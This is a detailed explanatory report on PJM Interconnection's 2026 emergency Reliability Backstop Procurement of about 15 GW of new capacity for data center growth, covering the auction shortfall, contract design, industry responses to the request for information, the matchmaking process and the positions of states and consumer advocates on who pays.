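# The response to PJM's April 2026 call for 15 gigawatts of new power supply

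## What PJM asked for in April 2026

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia, a region of about 67 million people. On April 10, 2026, it proposed a one-time emergency purchase of 14.9 gigawatts (GW) of new power supply, mainly to serve data centers. The purchase, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement (backstop procurement for short), was about 11 percent of what PJM had bought in its most recent regular auction and more than twice the shortfall that prompted the plan. A week later, PJM's consultant used a questionnaire to ask developers, data center companies and utilities whether they would take part, and on what terms.

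### Capacity and the auction that buys it

PJM directs the operation of power plants owned by other companies, plans new transmission lines and runs wholesale power markets. Companies called load-serving entities buy power in those markets for homes and businesses. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must accept PJM's market rules before they take effect, while the states oversee retail rates. PJM can therefore charge load-serving entities for new supply, but it does not bill households, and the states decide how much of that charge data centers and households each pay.

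One of the products on sale is capacity, a commitment to be able to supply power when the grid needs it. Sellers earn a daily payment for this commitment, on top of what they make from selling electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025), energy sales alone do not bring in enough to justify building plants that run only when demand peaks. Capacity payments are meant to fill this gap, which specialists call "missing money".

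PJM credits each type of resource with the output it expects at the riskiest hours, rather than its full nameplate size, because machinery fails, gas supplies run short in cold snaps, and solar panels produce nothing before a winter dawn. This accredited capacity can change. Between two recent auctions, PJM raised its rating for demand response, in which customers agree to cut their electricity use on request, from 69 to 92 percent, mostly because it had begun to require availability in all hours of the year. A 100-megawatt (MW) block of demand response therefore went from 69 MW of accredited capacity to 92 MW without any physical change.

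The main sale is the base capacity auction. PJM first sets the reliability requirement, which is its estimate of how much capacity the region will need, including a reserve for breakdowns and forecasting errors. Plant owners then offer capacity at prices they choose, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted seller receives the same clearing price, which load-serving entities pay and pass on to their customers. The commitment lasts one delivery year, from June 1 to May 31. PJM is supposed to hold the auction about three years ahead to give developers time to build, but repeated delays have shortened the lead time. It held the auction for the year beginning June 2027 in December 2025.

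Capacity was cheap for a decade, but the clearing price then jumped from $28.92 per megawatt of capacity per day (MW-day) for 2024/2025 to $269.92 for 2025/2026. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, took legal action against PJM in December 2024, and the settlement led to a temporary price cap and floor, known as the price collar. The next two auctions closed at the cap.

### The first shortfall

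The second auction fell short of PJM's reliability requirement. On December 17, 2025, PJM (2025) announced that the auction, for 2027/2028, had secured 134,479 MW at $333.44 per MW-day, worth $16.4 billion over the year. Utilities that meet their needs outside the auction added 11,299 MW, which left the total 6,623 MW below the requirement. The region as a whole had never before missed the requirement in these auctions, which, according to PJM's annual report, date from 2007. The previous auction had exceeded it by only 139 MW.

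PJM sets the requirement so that it expects supply to fall short no more than once in ten years. For 2027/2028 that meant a 20 percent reserve, but PJM announced a reserve of only 14.8 percent. The tariff, PJM's FERC-approved rulebook, calls for an inquiry after a shortfall this large. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) put the gap at 6,517 MW, after a deduction for customers who cut their use in response to prices, and the reserve at 14.4 percent, both slightly different from the figures announced earlier.

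Neither figure is a forecast of blackouts, because PJM expected a lower demand forecast, some postponed plant retirements and extra winter supply to bring the system "very close" to its standard by the time the year began. But forecast peak demand had risen by about 5,250 MW since the previous auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of that. New plants and upgrades in the auction added only 774 MW.

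High prices had evidently not been enough to get plants built. About 57 GW of projects had finished PJM's grid studies and could start construction, but many had stalled over permits, equipment, financing or local opposition. Since 2020, developers had abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed grid agreements. The price cap explains little of the immediate gap, since sellers had offered only about 810 MW above it, roughly an eighth of the missing capacity. In its inquiry, PJM put more weight on timing. A gigawatt of new demand can appear within 12 to 18 months, but the plants to serve it take considerably longer to build.

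The tariff already provided for a backstop purchase, but only after three auctions in a row had fallen short. The auction for 2029/2030 was the earliest that could be the third.

### The January principles and the board's letter

A month after the results, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM not to wait. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who lead the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, joined the governors in a nonbinding Statement of Principles Regarding PJM. The statement is dated January 16, 2026, but the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* gives January 15 as the signing date.

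The signatories wanted an emergency auction for new plants by September 2026, with prices guaranteed for 15 years. Under their proposal, PJM would first bill the load-serving entities whose new data centers had neither secured their own new capacity nor agreed to cut their use during shortages. It would then charge any remaining cost to load-serving entities still short of capacity. The governors agreed to have state regulators pass the charges on to the data centers and shield residential customers. The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) said data centers should pay for plants built on their behalf "whether they show up and use the power or not".

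The rest of the package concerned the ordinary market. The signatories asked PJM to keep the price collar for two more auctions, count only new demand backed by a real financial commitment, finish grid studies of new plants within 150 days, and reform the capacity market before the auction due in May 2027. Shapiro made extending the collar his condition for signing. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania estimated in *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap* that the extension would save consumers about $27 billion over two years.

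The federal signatories and PJM explained the shortage differently. In the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), officials blamed PJM for forcing nearly 17 GW of dependable plants offline during the Biden administration, and mentioned more than $15 billion of new plants. In its inquiry, PJM agreed that retirements had used up the region's old surplus, with about 54 GW closing between 2011 and 2023. But new gas plants had replaced much of theَclosed capacity while demand was flat, and PJM named the surge in demand as the main cause.

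The trade news site Utility Dive reported that no PJM representative attended the White House event. Hours later, PJM's board released its own decision, which followed a long consultation on large loads (very large new electricity users). In PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), the board declined to limit or queue new data centers. It encouraged them to bring new generation and promised such projects a faster route through the grid studies. Data centers that did not bring generation would come under a rule known as connect and manage. They could connect, but when supply ran short they might have to cut back or switch to backup generators before PJM called on its demand-response customers.

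The board also told staff to speed up the backstop procurement without waiting for two more failed auctions, because it doubted that the auction's one year of revenue could support new investment in plants that last for decades while costs were high and the rules kept changing. It ordered a wider review of the market as well. It described the backstop as a transitional measure because it did not want PJM to become a permanent buyer of long-term contracts.

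The White House and the governors agreed with PJM's board that a purchase was needed, but they differed on how to arrange it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026), the White House and the governors held that PJM needed no further consultation before filing new rules at FERC. The board thought the existing backstop rules were not detailed enough to use, and wanted to work out the design with PJM's members first. It set no date for the purchase and left open how to divide the cost, though it leaned toward charging the load-serving entities where demand was growing. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that month that she was "encouraged" by the cooperation and that the commission was ready to act quickly on any filing, according to Utility Dive.

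### The two phases of the April plan

PJM's board opened a fast-track consultation on April 8, and the plan followed two days later. PJM's one-page *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026) cites both January documents as its basis. PJM staff give the details in *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) and describe the purchase as a first step against a shortfall that could reach 50 to 60 GW within a decade.

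The 14.9 GW was a starting figure, based on the growth in large loads that PJM forecast between the summers of 2026 and 2029. PJM divided it among the areas in its region, leaving out utilities that supply themselves outside the auction. The utility that owns the local distribution wires in each area would then set the final number. It could subtract demand from data centers that had signed their own supply contracts or were willing to be cut off, and add demand that PJM had missed. Utility Dive reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies immediately expected the total to come down, because residential customers might end up paying for any excess.

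PJM planned to begin with bilateral matchmaking, from September 2026 to March 2027. PJM and its consultant, Charles River Associates, would act as confidential go-betweens, introducing data centers to developers of new supply. A data center could buy from several plants, and a plant could serve several customers. PJM would not supply a model contract or take part in the bargaining, and nobody would have to sign anything. Buyers and sellers had both told PJM that they preferred direct contracts, which let them divide the risks as they see fit. PJM's existing listing service for capacity was public, and companies made little use of it. PJM acknowledged that it had no direct experience of such contracting. Others had advised a six-month period, and PJM asked its members whether that was right.

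If the matchmaking did not fill the target, PJM would hold a central procurement for the remainder, starting in March 2027, and choose the projects itself. A PJM subsidiary would be the counterparty on behalf of the utilities, and each utility would pay in proportion to its share of the target.

Only new supply could compete, including new plants, additions to existing plants, restarts of plants that had shut down, and new demand response and small local resources such as batteries. Keeping an old plant open past its retirement date, relicensing it or switching its fuel did not qualify. Projects had to be running by June 1, 2031, with their grid upgrades finished, and could not have already sold capacity in a base auction.

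PJM would select projects in two stages. Developers would first have to show that their project was feasible, with evidence such as control of the site, plans for permits and financing, a construction schedule and proof that major equipment was on order. They would also need to have built something similar. PJM would then rank the projects that passed by their average price over the contract and accept them from the cheapest up, until it reached the target or ran out of offers. Staff had considered giving credit for an earlier start or a more dependable technology, but dropped the idea as too subjective. A plant that could open in 2028 would therefore rank below a slightly cheaper one due in 2031.

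Developers with winning bids would get no priority in the queue for grid connections. They would go through the standard studies and pay any upgrade costs above what they had allowed for in their bids.

### How the contracts would pay

Bidders could ask for contracts of 2 to 15 years, so the governors' 15-year guarantee became the maximum. Each winner would receive the price in its own bid instead of a common clearing price. PJM intended to cap the bids but had not yet set the cap. It also had not decided whether to publish the cap, since a known cap might influence the private negotiations in the first phase.

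Payment would run through a contract for differences, which tops up a plant's auction revenue to the agreed price and takes back any excess. Suppose the owner of a plant with 100 MW of accredited capacity wins a contract at $500 per MW-day. The owner must also offer the plant into the base capacity auction every year at $0, which all but ensures that PJM accepts it. If the auction clears at $325 per MW-day, the capped price at which the July 2026 auction closed according to the American Public Power Association, the plant earns $325 from the auction and $175 from the contract. The top-up on 100 MW is $17,500 a day, or about $6.4 million a year. If the auction clears at $600, the owner pays back $100 per MW-day, or about $3.7 million a year. The plant's capacity revenue is $18.25 million a year in both cases.

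The utilities fund the top-up when capacity prices are low and receive the repayment when prices are high. The second half of the example is rather theoretical, though. PJM's independent market monitor calculated in January that the auction rules FERC had just approved would allow a maximum price of $526. A $500 contract could therefore return at most $26 per MW-day to the utilities, while a slump in auction prices could cost them many times as much.

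The contract would stabilize only one of a plant's sources of income. PJM considered guaranteeing revenue from energy sales too, but decided against it because doing so would be complex and might weaken a plant's incentive to perform. Owners would also bear the risk that PJM lowered their accreditation during the contract. An owner who delivered less than promised would lose the payment for the missing megawatts and also owe a charge of 20 percent of the contract price, and could not make up the gap from another plant. PJM would waive the charge if late grid upgrades were the sole cause of a delay, and would drop it once connect and manage ended. It would cancel the contract after three years of delay.

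Bidders had to post collateral to cover those penalties before PJM chose any projects. In PJM's example, a 15-year bid for 100 MW at $400 per MW-day required about $15.5 million.

### The request for information

PJM had its consultant issue a request for information to find out who would accept these terms. Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop* (2026) contains three questionnaires, each for a different part of the industry.

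The first questionnaire was for data center companies and large manufacturers and covered the size, timing, location and status of their projects. Utilities and load-serving entities could answer on their behalf. The second was for suppliers (developers, plant owners and investors) and covered their technology, capacity and expected opening date. Owners of existing plants could also respond, even though the April plan favored new supply. In both questionnaires, the consultant asked what would make a direct contract possible and how PJM could help bring one about. Suppliers could also explain when a purchase run by PJM would make a project easier to finance.

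The third questionnaire dealt with law and regulation. PJM asked utilities and load-serving entities which arrangements they could carry out under existing rules and which would need new tariffs or state action. State commissions and energy offices could respond if they wished.

Responding did not commit the companies or PJM to anything. Companies could submit partial replies, tick boxes and give ranges instead of exact figures, and PJM reserved the right not to act on the results. A large number of replies would therefore be evidence of interest, but much weaker evidence that plants would be built.

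PJM also promised not to publish individual responses, though it could release anonymous summaries and use them in regulatory filings. During the matchmaking, it could show a company's answers to a limited number of others, who had to agree in writing to keep them confidential. By responding, a company consented to this and gave up some of its protection under PJM's rules. The public record of who responded therefore depends on what PJM chose to summarize and what companies disclosed themselves.

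The document is dated April 17 and sets a May 6 deadline. The June 30 version of PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) instead gives April 13 as the date the request opened, and reports about 450 responses.

### From the proposal to the amended filing

The April timetable did not last. In May PJM moved the central procurement up from March 2027 to September 2026 (Acharya, *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*, 2026). It filed the plan at FERC at the end of July (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). On September 29 FERC accepted most of the plan but not its method of dividing the costs, and PJM put off the purchase a day before bidding was due to open (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). On October 29 PJM filed an amended version with a starting date of March 1, 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files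 Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

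## Which generators and data center developers came forward

Far more suppliers than data center developers answered PJM's request for information. In slides dated May 27, the consultant Charles River Associates counted 456 submissions from 119 organizations (PJM, 2026). Of these, 397 described supply projects, 47 described large loads, and 12 dealt with legal and regulatory obstacles.

The 397 and the 47 are counts of projects, so a developer with ten sites could account for ten submissions. The number of organizations may also be slightly inflated. The total of 119 is exactly the sum of the 21 organizations on the demand side, 87 on the supply side and 11 utilities, so any organization that answered more than one questionnaire was counted more than once.

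| | Large loads | Supply projects |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 47 | 397 |
| Organizations | 21 | 87 |
| Total size | about 40 GW (estimate) | about 136 GW |
| Average project | about 850 MW | about 350 MW |
| Median project | about 300 MW | about 200 MW |
| Ready to engage now | 91% | 72% |
| **Contract length** | **Preferred** | **Minimum** |
| 15 years or more | 21% | 32% |
| 10 to 15 years | 21% | 33% |
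| 5 to 10 years | 3% | 16% |
| Under 5 years | – | 5% |
| Flexible | 55% | 13% |

### What the demand figures mean

Charles River Associates gave no total for demand. The 40 GW in the table is an estimate, 47 projects multiplied by their average size of 850 MW, and is well over twice the 14.9 GW that PJM proposed to buy in April. The largest projects make up most of it. Because the median is 300 MW, the smallest 24 projects total about 7 GW at most, which leaves roughly 33 GW for the other 23, or more than 1.4 GW each on average. The total would shrink considerably if developers canceled two or three of the largest projects or moved them to another region.

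The estimate may include some double counting, because utilities and load-serving entities could answer on behalf of their customers. It may also omit some projects, because answering was voluntary and 21 organizations are unlikely to be everyone planning a data center in 13 states.

According to the consultant, most of the large loads were at an advanced stage of development and wanted firm service, meaning power they could count on even when supply ran short. Under connect and manage, a data center without its own new capacity might not get firm service, so these developers had their own reason to sign up for new supply.

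### What the supply figures mean

The projects on offer totaled 136 GW of installed capacity, about nine times the April target. PJM would accredit them for less, but even if it credited only half, they would provide more than four times the target. Their stage of development is a bigger reason for doubt.

About 58 percent of the projects were still in permitting, 12 percent were securing a site, and 11 percent were only concepts. Another 7 percent had all their permits, and 3 percent were under construction. If the projects in these last two groups were of average size, they would total about 14 GW of installed capacity, slightly less than the accredited capacity PJM wanted. Most suppliers were aiming to open in the early 2030s.

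The remaining 9 percent, or about 12 GW by the same rough estimate, were already operating. Existing plants qualified for the central procurement only if their owners expanded them, but a data center could still buy from them privately.

PJM was more impressed by the number of companies that said they were ready to take part. In the June 30 version of its plan, *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), PJM staff cited a "strong preference for bilateral matchmaking" and an overwhelming majority prepared to participate immediately. But the consultant's slides don't show how many respondents preferred a private contract to a central purchase, and being ready to engage meant little more than being ready to talk.

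Contract length does not look like a serious obstacle. About two-thirds of the supply projects needed contracts of at least ten years, and only 3 percent of the large loads preferred shorter ones. Some developers probably skipped the question, since no whole number of projects out of 47 rounds to 3 percent. Nearly a third of the supply projects needed 15 years or more, and PJM's central procurement would offer at most 15.

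### The 811 requests to connect to the grid

Developers also applied to connect projects to PJM's grid that spring. PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it worked through a backlog and rewrote its process. When it reopened, it received 811 requests totaling 220 GW, Zhang (2026) reported on April 30 in *More than 800 generation projects seek to connect to PJM*. Applicants had to put down money and prove that they controlled a site, so the requests are better evidence of intent than a questionnaire that cost nothing to fill in.

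After an initial screening, PJM accepted 715 of the projects for study, with a total nameplate capacity of 201.5 GW. Natural gas made up almost half of that capacity, with 99.8 GW from 147 projects, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026). Storage had the most projects, 314, but only 60 GW. Another 24 projects were nuclear, with 17.3 GW, and 117 were solar, with 11.8 GW. Wind, solar-storage hybrids and other sources made up the remaining 12.6 GW or so.

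The 220 GW and the 136 GW should not be added together. The questionnaire was due nine days after the window for connection requests closed, and developers probably entered many of the same projects in both.

Past experience suggests that developers will build only a small part of either total. Since 2020, PJM has processed more than 300 GW of requests. Zhang reported that 103 GW had reached a signed connection agreement but only 23 GW was in service, and that developers had withdrawn nearly three-quarters of the projects. If the same share entered service, the 136 GW in the questionnaire would yield about 10 GW. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the projects with agreements may still open and PJM designed the new process to discourage speculative ones. But in August, PJM still counted 51 GW of projects with signed agreements, many of them stalled or delayed.

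Glen Thomas, who heads the PJM Power Providers Group, a trade association of generators, had a more hopeful explanation for the stalled projects. Thomas (2026) argued in June that developers were ready to build but needed transmission lines and contracts with data centers (*In PJM, power developers are ready to build*).

### Which companies are known by name

The replies were confidential, so the names of possible buyers and sellers come from other sources. Some companies have told investors or the press about their plans. Others answered separate surveys on the design of the purchase, and PJM published those answers with names attached. Companies that commented on the design did not necessarily offer a project, and only a few have publicly said more than that.

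Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG), a New Jersey energy company, is the clearest case of a generator coming forward. *PSEG offers data center supply proposals in PJM's bilateral contracting process* (Howland, 2026) reported in August that the company had submitted supply proposals to PJM's matchmaking process. Company officials said its unregulated generation business was looking for opportunities to supply data centers in the region.

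Constellation, which owns a large fleet of nuclear plants, was less specific. On its second-quarter earnings call, Constellation (2026) told investors that the projects it had put into the connection queue ranged from upgrades of existing plants to batteries and peakers (plants that run only when demand is high). One executive called the private market "a place where we can get those things done" and said the company would see what was left for the backstop procurement.

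In comments that PJM (2026) collected by May 1, Tenaska, an independent power developer, supported starting with private contracts. Whether it would bid in the central procurement depended largely on how much risk PJM left with developers. Members of MAREC Action, a renewable energy group, were also interested in participating, but said in the same survey that many details were still open.

Several other generators had taken positions before the questionnaire went out. In February, Vistra, AlphaGen and Earthrise joined Constellation in a proposal. NRG, Invenergy and Dominion Energy, which owns both power plants and a utility, answered a survey that month. In the replies released by PJM (2026), NRG wanted any purchase to give large loads a way to support new plants, privately or through PJM, and to impose consequences on loads that failed to secure enough capacity. Dominion favored a request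 for proposals to match willing buyers with sellers, which is close to what PJM later arranged.

Individual data center companies are much harder to identify. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, was their main public representative in the debate. The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large corporate users of power, took no position on the plan as a whole in the May survey. Buyers have stayed quiet partly for commercial reasons. Constellation told investors that it lets customers decide how and when to disclose their agreements so they can protect their purchasing strategies.

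### Why buyers and sellers wanted private contracts

For a data center, the main attraction was a way to avoid connect and manage. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains that a load-serving entity can point to a contract with qualifying new supply elsewhere in PJM, so a company can count as having brought its own capacity without building a power plant next door. The data center would then have a stronger claim to firm service.

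In its *DCC Connect & Manage Alternative* (2026), the Data Center Coalition accepted that large new loads should come with new capacity, but it wanted its members to choose how to obtain it. With ten utilities and power cooperatives, including Exelon, Dominion and PPL, it proposed its own design in Joint EDCs and Data Center Coalition's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Package* (2026). The group supported the matchmaking because buyers and sellers could negotiate their own terms and keep the risks inside their contracts. But it thought companies would not have enough time to finish those contracts before the central procurement, which PJM then planned for September. A data center might pay for capacity through PJM while still negotiating for its own.

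Under the group's design, PJM would buy only what load-serving entities or data centers asked it to buy. Each subscriber would state how many megawatts it wanted and post collateral to protect everyone else if it failed to pay. If a data center changed supplier, the obligation would move with it.

The group also wanted to limit the average price to about $555 per MW-day. PJM would accept offers from the cheapest up and stop when the next one would push the average over the limit, even if it had not reached its target. For example, if four plants of equal size offered $475, $500, $525 and $600, PJM would accept them all, because they average $525. The most expensive plant could ask for up to $720 and still be accepted.

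This was the only proposal to win a supermajority among PJM's members, according to the National Law Review. PJM's board rejected it because it could not be sure that the purchase would cover the near-term shortfall. The objection is serious because data center companies that expected to find cheaper options, or that doubted their own plans, could subscribe for very little power, and PJM would still have a shortage.

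Sellers had their own reasons for preferring direct contracts. In the February survey, MAREC Action argued that developers and data centers face many different commercial risks and can divide them more efficiently in a tailored agreement. It said strict terms in a standard PJM contract would lead developers to raise their bids or stay away, while overly lenient terms might leave buyers without their capacity on time. The group wanted any central purchase to be voluntary.

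Tenaska complained more specifically that, under the central procurement, lenders would see the unguaranteed income from energy sales as a risk. A private contract could cover energy as well as capacity. It could also run for more than 15 years or allow a later opening date, and Tenaska asked PJM to confirm that its limits for the central procurement would not apply to private contracts. PJM's June proposal left the terms and conditions of these contracts to the parties.

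Owners of existing plants wanted buyers to get credit for private contracts with some existing plants as well as new ones. The *Joint Stakeholder Proposal for Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), from Constellation, Vistra, AlphaGen, and Earthrise, would reduce buyers' backstop costs if they had contracts with "at risk" resources, including new plants, expansions, plants that would otherwise retire, and some nuclear plants that need a license extension. Under PJM's narrower June proposal, a contract could reduce the amount PJM had to buy only if it brought new accredited capacity to the system and served a load due to start in the 2028/2029 delivery year.

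Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, defended the role of existing plants on the earnings call. In his example, a data center uses batteries or backup generators during the few hours when the grid is short, but still has to buy energy for the other 99 percent of the year, which existing plants can supply quickly. If every data center had to wait for a new power plant, he said, "we might as well hand over the keys to China". His argument is sound about energy, but PJM's immediate problem was capacity in the hours of greatest risk. A contract with an existing nuclear plant adds no capacity in those hours unless the plant expands or would otherwise have closed.

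### The trouble with financing them

The American Clean Power Association, a trade group for renewable energy and storage companies, made the most detailed case against relying on private contracts. In its answers to the May survey, it gave the plan conditional support but warned that many independent developers would be unable to use the matchmaking.

Such developers usually set up a separate company for each plant and borrow against that plant alone. If the plant earns too little, the lender has no claim on the developer's other assets, so it wants to be confident of the revenue before it lends. In the central procurement, a PJM subsidiary would owe the payments and the cost would be spread widely, whereas in a private contract the lender relies on one buyer for up to 15 years. Many buyers have no public credit rating, the association wrote, and even the largest cloud companies can't recover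 their costs from customers the way a regulated utility can.

The lender would also have to study a new contract for every project, because PJM had not published a model contract. Nor could the lender be sure that the contract would achieve its purpose, because a data center signs to avoid connect and manage, and PJM would decide only later whether the supply qualified. The association expected a two-tier market in which large companies that can build from their own funds sign contracts and independent developers do not.

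It asked PJM to provide a model contract, rule on each project's eligibility before contracts were signed, and consider letting its subsidiary act as a guarantor between buyer and seller. PJM still declined in June to write a model contract, because it believed companies would sign more deals if they could set their own terms. That may be true of a company like Constellation, which has an established fleet and customers with good credit, but setting its own terms is less helpful to a developer whose bank has never seen such a contract.

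Another participant in the February survey warned that if a plant is late or never opens, the data center matched with it bears the whole loss. The respondent suggested pooling buyers and sellers, so that each buyer would bear only a small part of the loss from a failed project. But pooling would reduce some of the freedom that other companies valued in private contracts.

### How the matchmaking works

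When PJM moved the central procurement up to September, it decided to run the matchmaking at the same time. Charles River Associates issued a request for proposals on June 9, with responses due at noon on July 21. Companies that wanted a match had to respond even if they had already filled in the questionnaire.

The new forms asked for much more detail. Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Bilateral Request for Proposal (RFP)* (2026) required suppliers to give their position in the connection queue, their earliest opening date and the type of contract they preferred. Data center developers had to state how much power they wanted, when they needed it and how quickly their demand would grow. Both sides described their credit and the security they could offer or would accept, such as a letter of credit or a parent company's guarantee. The consultant would not consider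 a project if its form lacked a mandatory item. Like the questionnaire, the forms did not commit anyone to a deal.

The consultant, Charles River Associates, had explained its method in *PJM Reliability Backstop Bilateral Matchmaking Process Overview* (2026). It first rules out pairs of buyers and suppliers that cannot work because of their location, timing or size. It then scores the remaining pairs by how likely they are to sign, based on the amount of power, the buyer's credit and the terms each side wants. Each buyer receives a shortlist of suppliers that also reflects preferences such as technology. The consultant then shares contact details and sets up a first meeting.

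Projects in the same part of the grid get priority. In later rounds, the consultant can ignore distance if a buyer needs only accredited capacity. Projects that go unmatched or whose talks fail return to the pool for another round.

Many suppliers will probably remain unmatched even if the matchmaking works well, because the questionnaire drew more than three megawatts of installed supply for every estimated megawatt of demand, and more than eight supply projects for every large load. Data center developers can therefore be selective, while suppliers may need the central procurement as a second chance. PJM allowed suppliers to enter both the matchmaking and the central procurement, but bids in the procurement were binding, so a company could not withdraw one to sign a better private deal. Suppliers whose bids lost could return to the matchmaking.

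### Matches and contracts since August

The consultant expected to make the first matches in late August. PJM said in a fact sheet on the plan it filed at FERC that the matching rounds would continue for six to nine months. Neither PJM nor Charles River Associates appears to have published the number of matches made since then or the number of contracts, if any, that resulted.

Constellation has announced the largest private deals of any generator during this period. It told investors that it had signed about 920 MW of nuclear contracts since its previous earnings call, with investment-grade customers and an average length of 18.5 years. The contracts start between 2029 and 2032, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Constellation did not name the customers or plants, although Dominguez noted that most of its fleet is in PJM.

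These contracts almost certainly did not come out of the matchmaking, because Constellation signed them before the first matches were due. They are also weak evidence of new construction, since the company did not tell investors that any of the 920 MW was additional capacity. However, Dominguez did connect the company's progress to PJM's rules. In March, he said regulatory uncertainty was holding up long-term agreements. By the summer, he thought PJM's progress had given customers more confidence to plan and sign contracts.

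PJM Inside Lines announced in October that the central procurement would be delayed to March 1, 2027, which gives the other companies more time. If the first matches arrived on schedule, buyers and sellers will have had about six months to negotiate before PJM starts buying, roughly the head start PJM planned in April.

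## What states and consumer advocates demanded

States and consumer advocates had few objections to private contracts, since a data center company that buys its own supply also pays for it. State regulators, consumer advocates, environmental groups and PJM's market monitor broadly agreed that data centers should also pay for the power that nobody bought privately. They disagreed with PJM, and sometimes with one another, over who should decide how much of that power to buy and how far to separate data centers from other customers.

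### The case for charging data centers

Consumer advocates are public offices or nonprofit groups that represent households and small businesses in utility cases. Six of them, from Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, made the fullest case on March 11, in a paper by the Joint Consumer Advocates (2026). They began by citing earlier requests and promises. In January, the White House and the governors had asked PJM to charge the load-serving entities that serve new data centers. In February, President Trump said in his State of the Union address that technology companies were obligated to provide for their own power needs. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to "build, bring, or buy" the new supply they needed and to pay its full cost.

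The demands rest on cost causation, the rule of thumb in utility regulation that whoever makes an expense necessary should pay it. PJM attributed nearly all the latest growth in its forecast of peak demand to data centers. Delaware's advocate said residential customers would not benefit from the added supply. That is an overstatement, because a shortage raises the risk of blackouts for everyone unless data centers are the first to cut back.

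The advocates were at least as worried about risk. If a company canceled a data center, PJM would still owe 15 years of payments to the plant whose capacity it had bought for that data center. In August, the advocates calculated that, at $555 per MW-day, canceling one 1,000 MW data center could leave customers paying more than $3 billion for capacity they didn't need. That figure doesn't subtract the value the capacity would still have in the regular auction. They thought the technology companies could bear this risk far more easily than households. Four of the seven companies that signed the pledge were each worth more than $1.6 trillion and had credit ratings of AA- or better, though not every data center developer is that creditworthy.

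The Data Center Coalition, which represents data center companies, commissioned a report in May that found no historical evidence that data centers were raising residential electricity costs under existing rates. The same report attributed about half of the recent increase in PJM's capacity prices to data center growth, and the rest to market rules, supply constraints and plant retirements. Consumers for Better Grid's *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026) puts the cost of data centers to consumers at $29.4 billion over the last four auctions. The coalition said in July that the industry was committed to paying its full energy costs, so the main dispute was over what those costs include.

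All 13 governors signed the January principles, with Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro insisting on a longer price collar. By late July, the governors of Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia had also joined the pledge. But PJM told FERC in its July filing that the plan "relies on each of the PJM states" to decide which customers pay, Utility Dive reported, in effect leaving the states to carry out what their own governors had demanded.

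### Who should decide how much to buy

The Maryland, Pennsylvania and Delaware advocates presented a joint list of requirements to PJM in February, which Illinois's attorney general and Citizens Utility Board also backed. Under their proposal, load-serving entities would submit offers to buy capacity for data centers, and those offers would determine how much PJM bought. The entities that received the capacity would pay its whole cost. All supply would have to be new and deliverable, and both buyers and sellers would post collateral.

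After June 1, 2028, a large customer could connect only if its supplier bought enough capacity through the backstop to cover the customer's demand plus a reserve, if the customer brought that much new capacity itself, or if it accepted connect and manage.

Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, also asked PJM to follow the January principles, in comments that PJM (2026) published that month. New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel objected to buying the entire shortfall, because PJM would then have to bill customers who had not agreed to pay.

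The advocates preferred companies' offers over PJM's forecast because a company that has to put money down has good reason to ask only for the power it expects to use. The forecast could include "ghost load", which is demand from data centers that never open. Offers would also settle in advance who would pay.

PJM initially agreed. In a working paper on February 18, its staff strongly favored letting buyers set the quantity. But by March 5, they planned to start from PJM's own forecast and let buyers adjust it. The advocates complained that this shifted the risk of overbuying from data centers to everyone else, because PJM would charge an area for supply bought to serve data centers that might not be built.

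The staff of New Jersey's utility regulator, the Board of Public Utilities, wanted data centers to set both the quantity and the price. They said in the February survey published by PJM that data centers unwilling to pay should be subject to curtailment. But they also recognized that existing customers might face a shortage, and suggested a separate auction for them before the one for data centers. Pennsylvania's advocate wanted to leave ordinary growth to the regular auction, so that data centers could pay the entire backstop bill.

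Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade association, took no position in February on whether PJM should make the purchase. But it wanted buyers' offers to set the target, and it said PJM should not charge only certain new customers if it bought for all growth in demand. It also suggested buying in more than one round, so that PJM could wait for a newer forecast before buying the rest.

PJM's board rejected voluntary subscriptions in July. The advocates replied that PJM's own plan might also fail to cover the shortfall, because some utilities could opt out. They calculated that three Virginia cooperatives alone might withdraw 1,941 MW, or 28 percent of the target, which by then was 6,831 MW.

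That was a fair point in August, but PJM removed the exemption for municipal utilities and cooperatives in October. The advocates' model also depended on the threat of curtailment. If a data center can get firm service without subscribing, its owner may wait and let others pay for the new plants. FERC rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan in October, so the board's doubts look more justified now than they did in July.

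### Data centers in the regular auction

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, did not think a separate purchase alone would protect other customers. It wrote in *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) that the most important test of any plan is who bears the costs and risks of serving data centers. It thought PJM's plan failed this test because it left new data centers in the base capacity auction.

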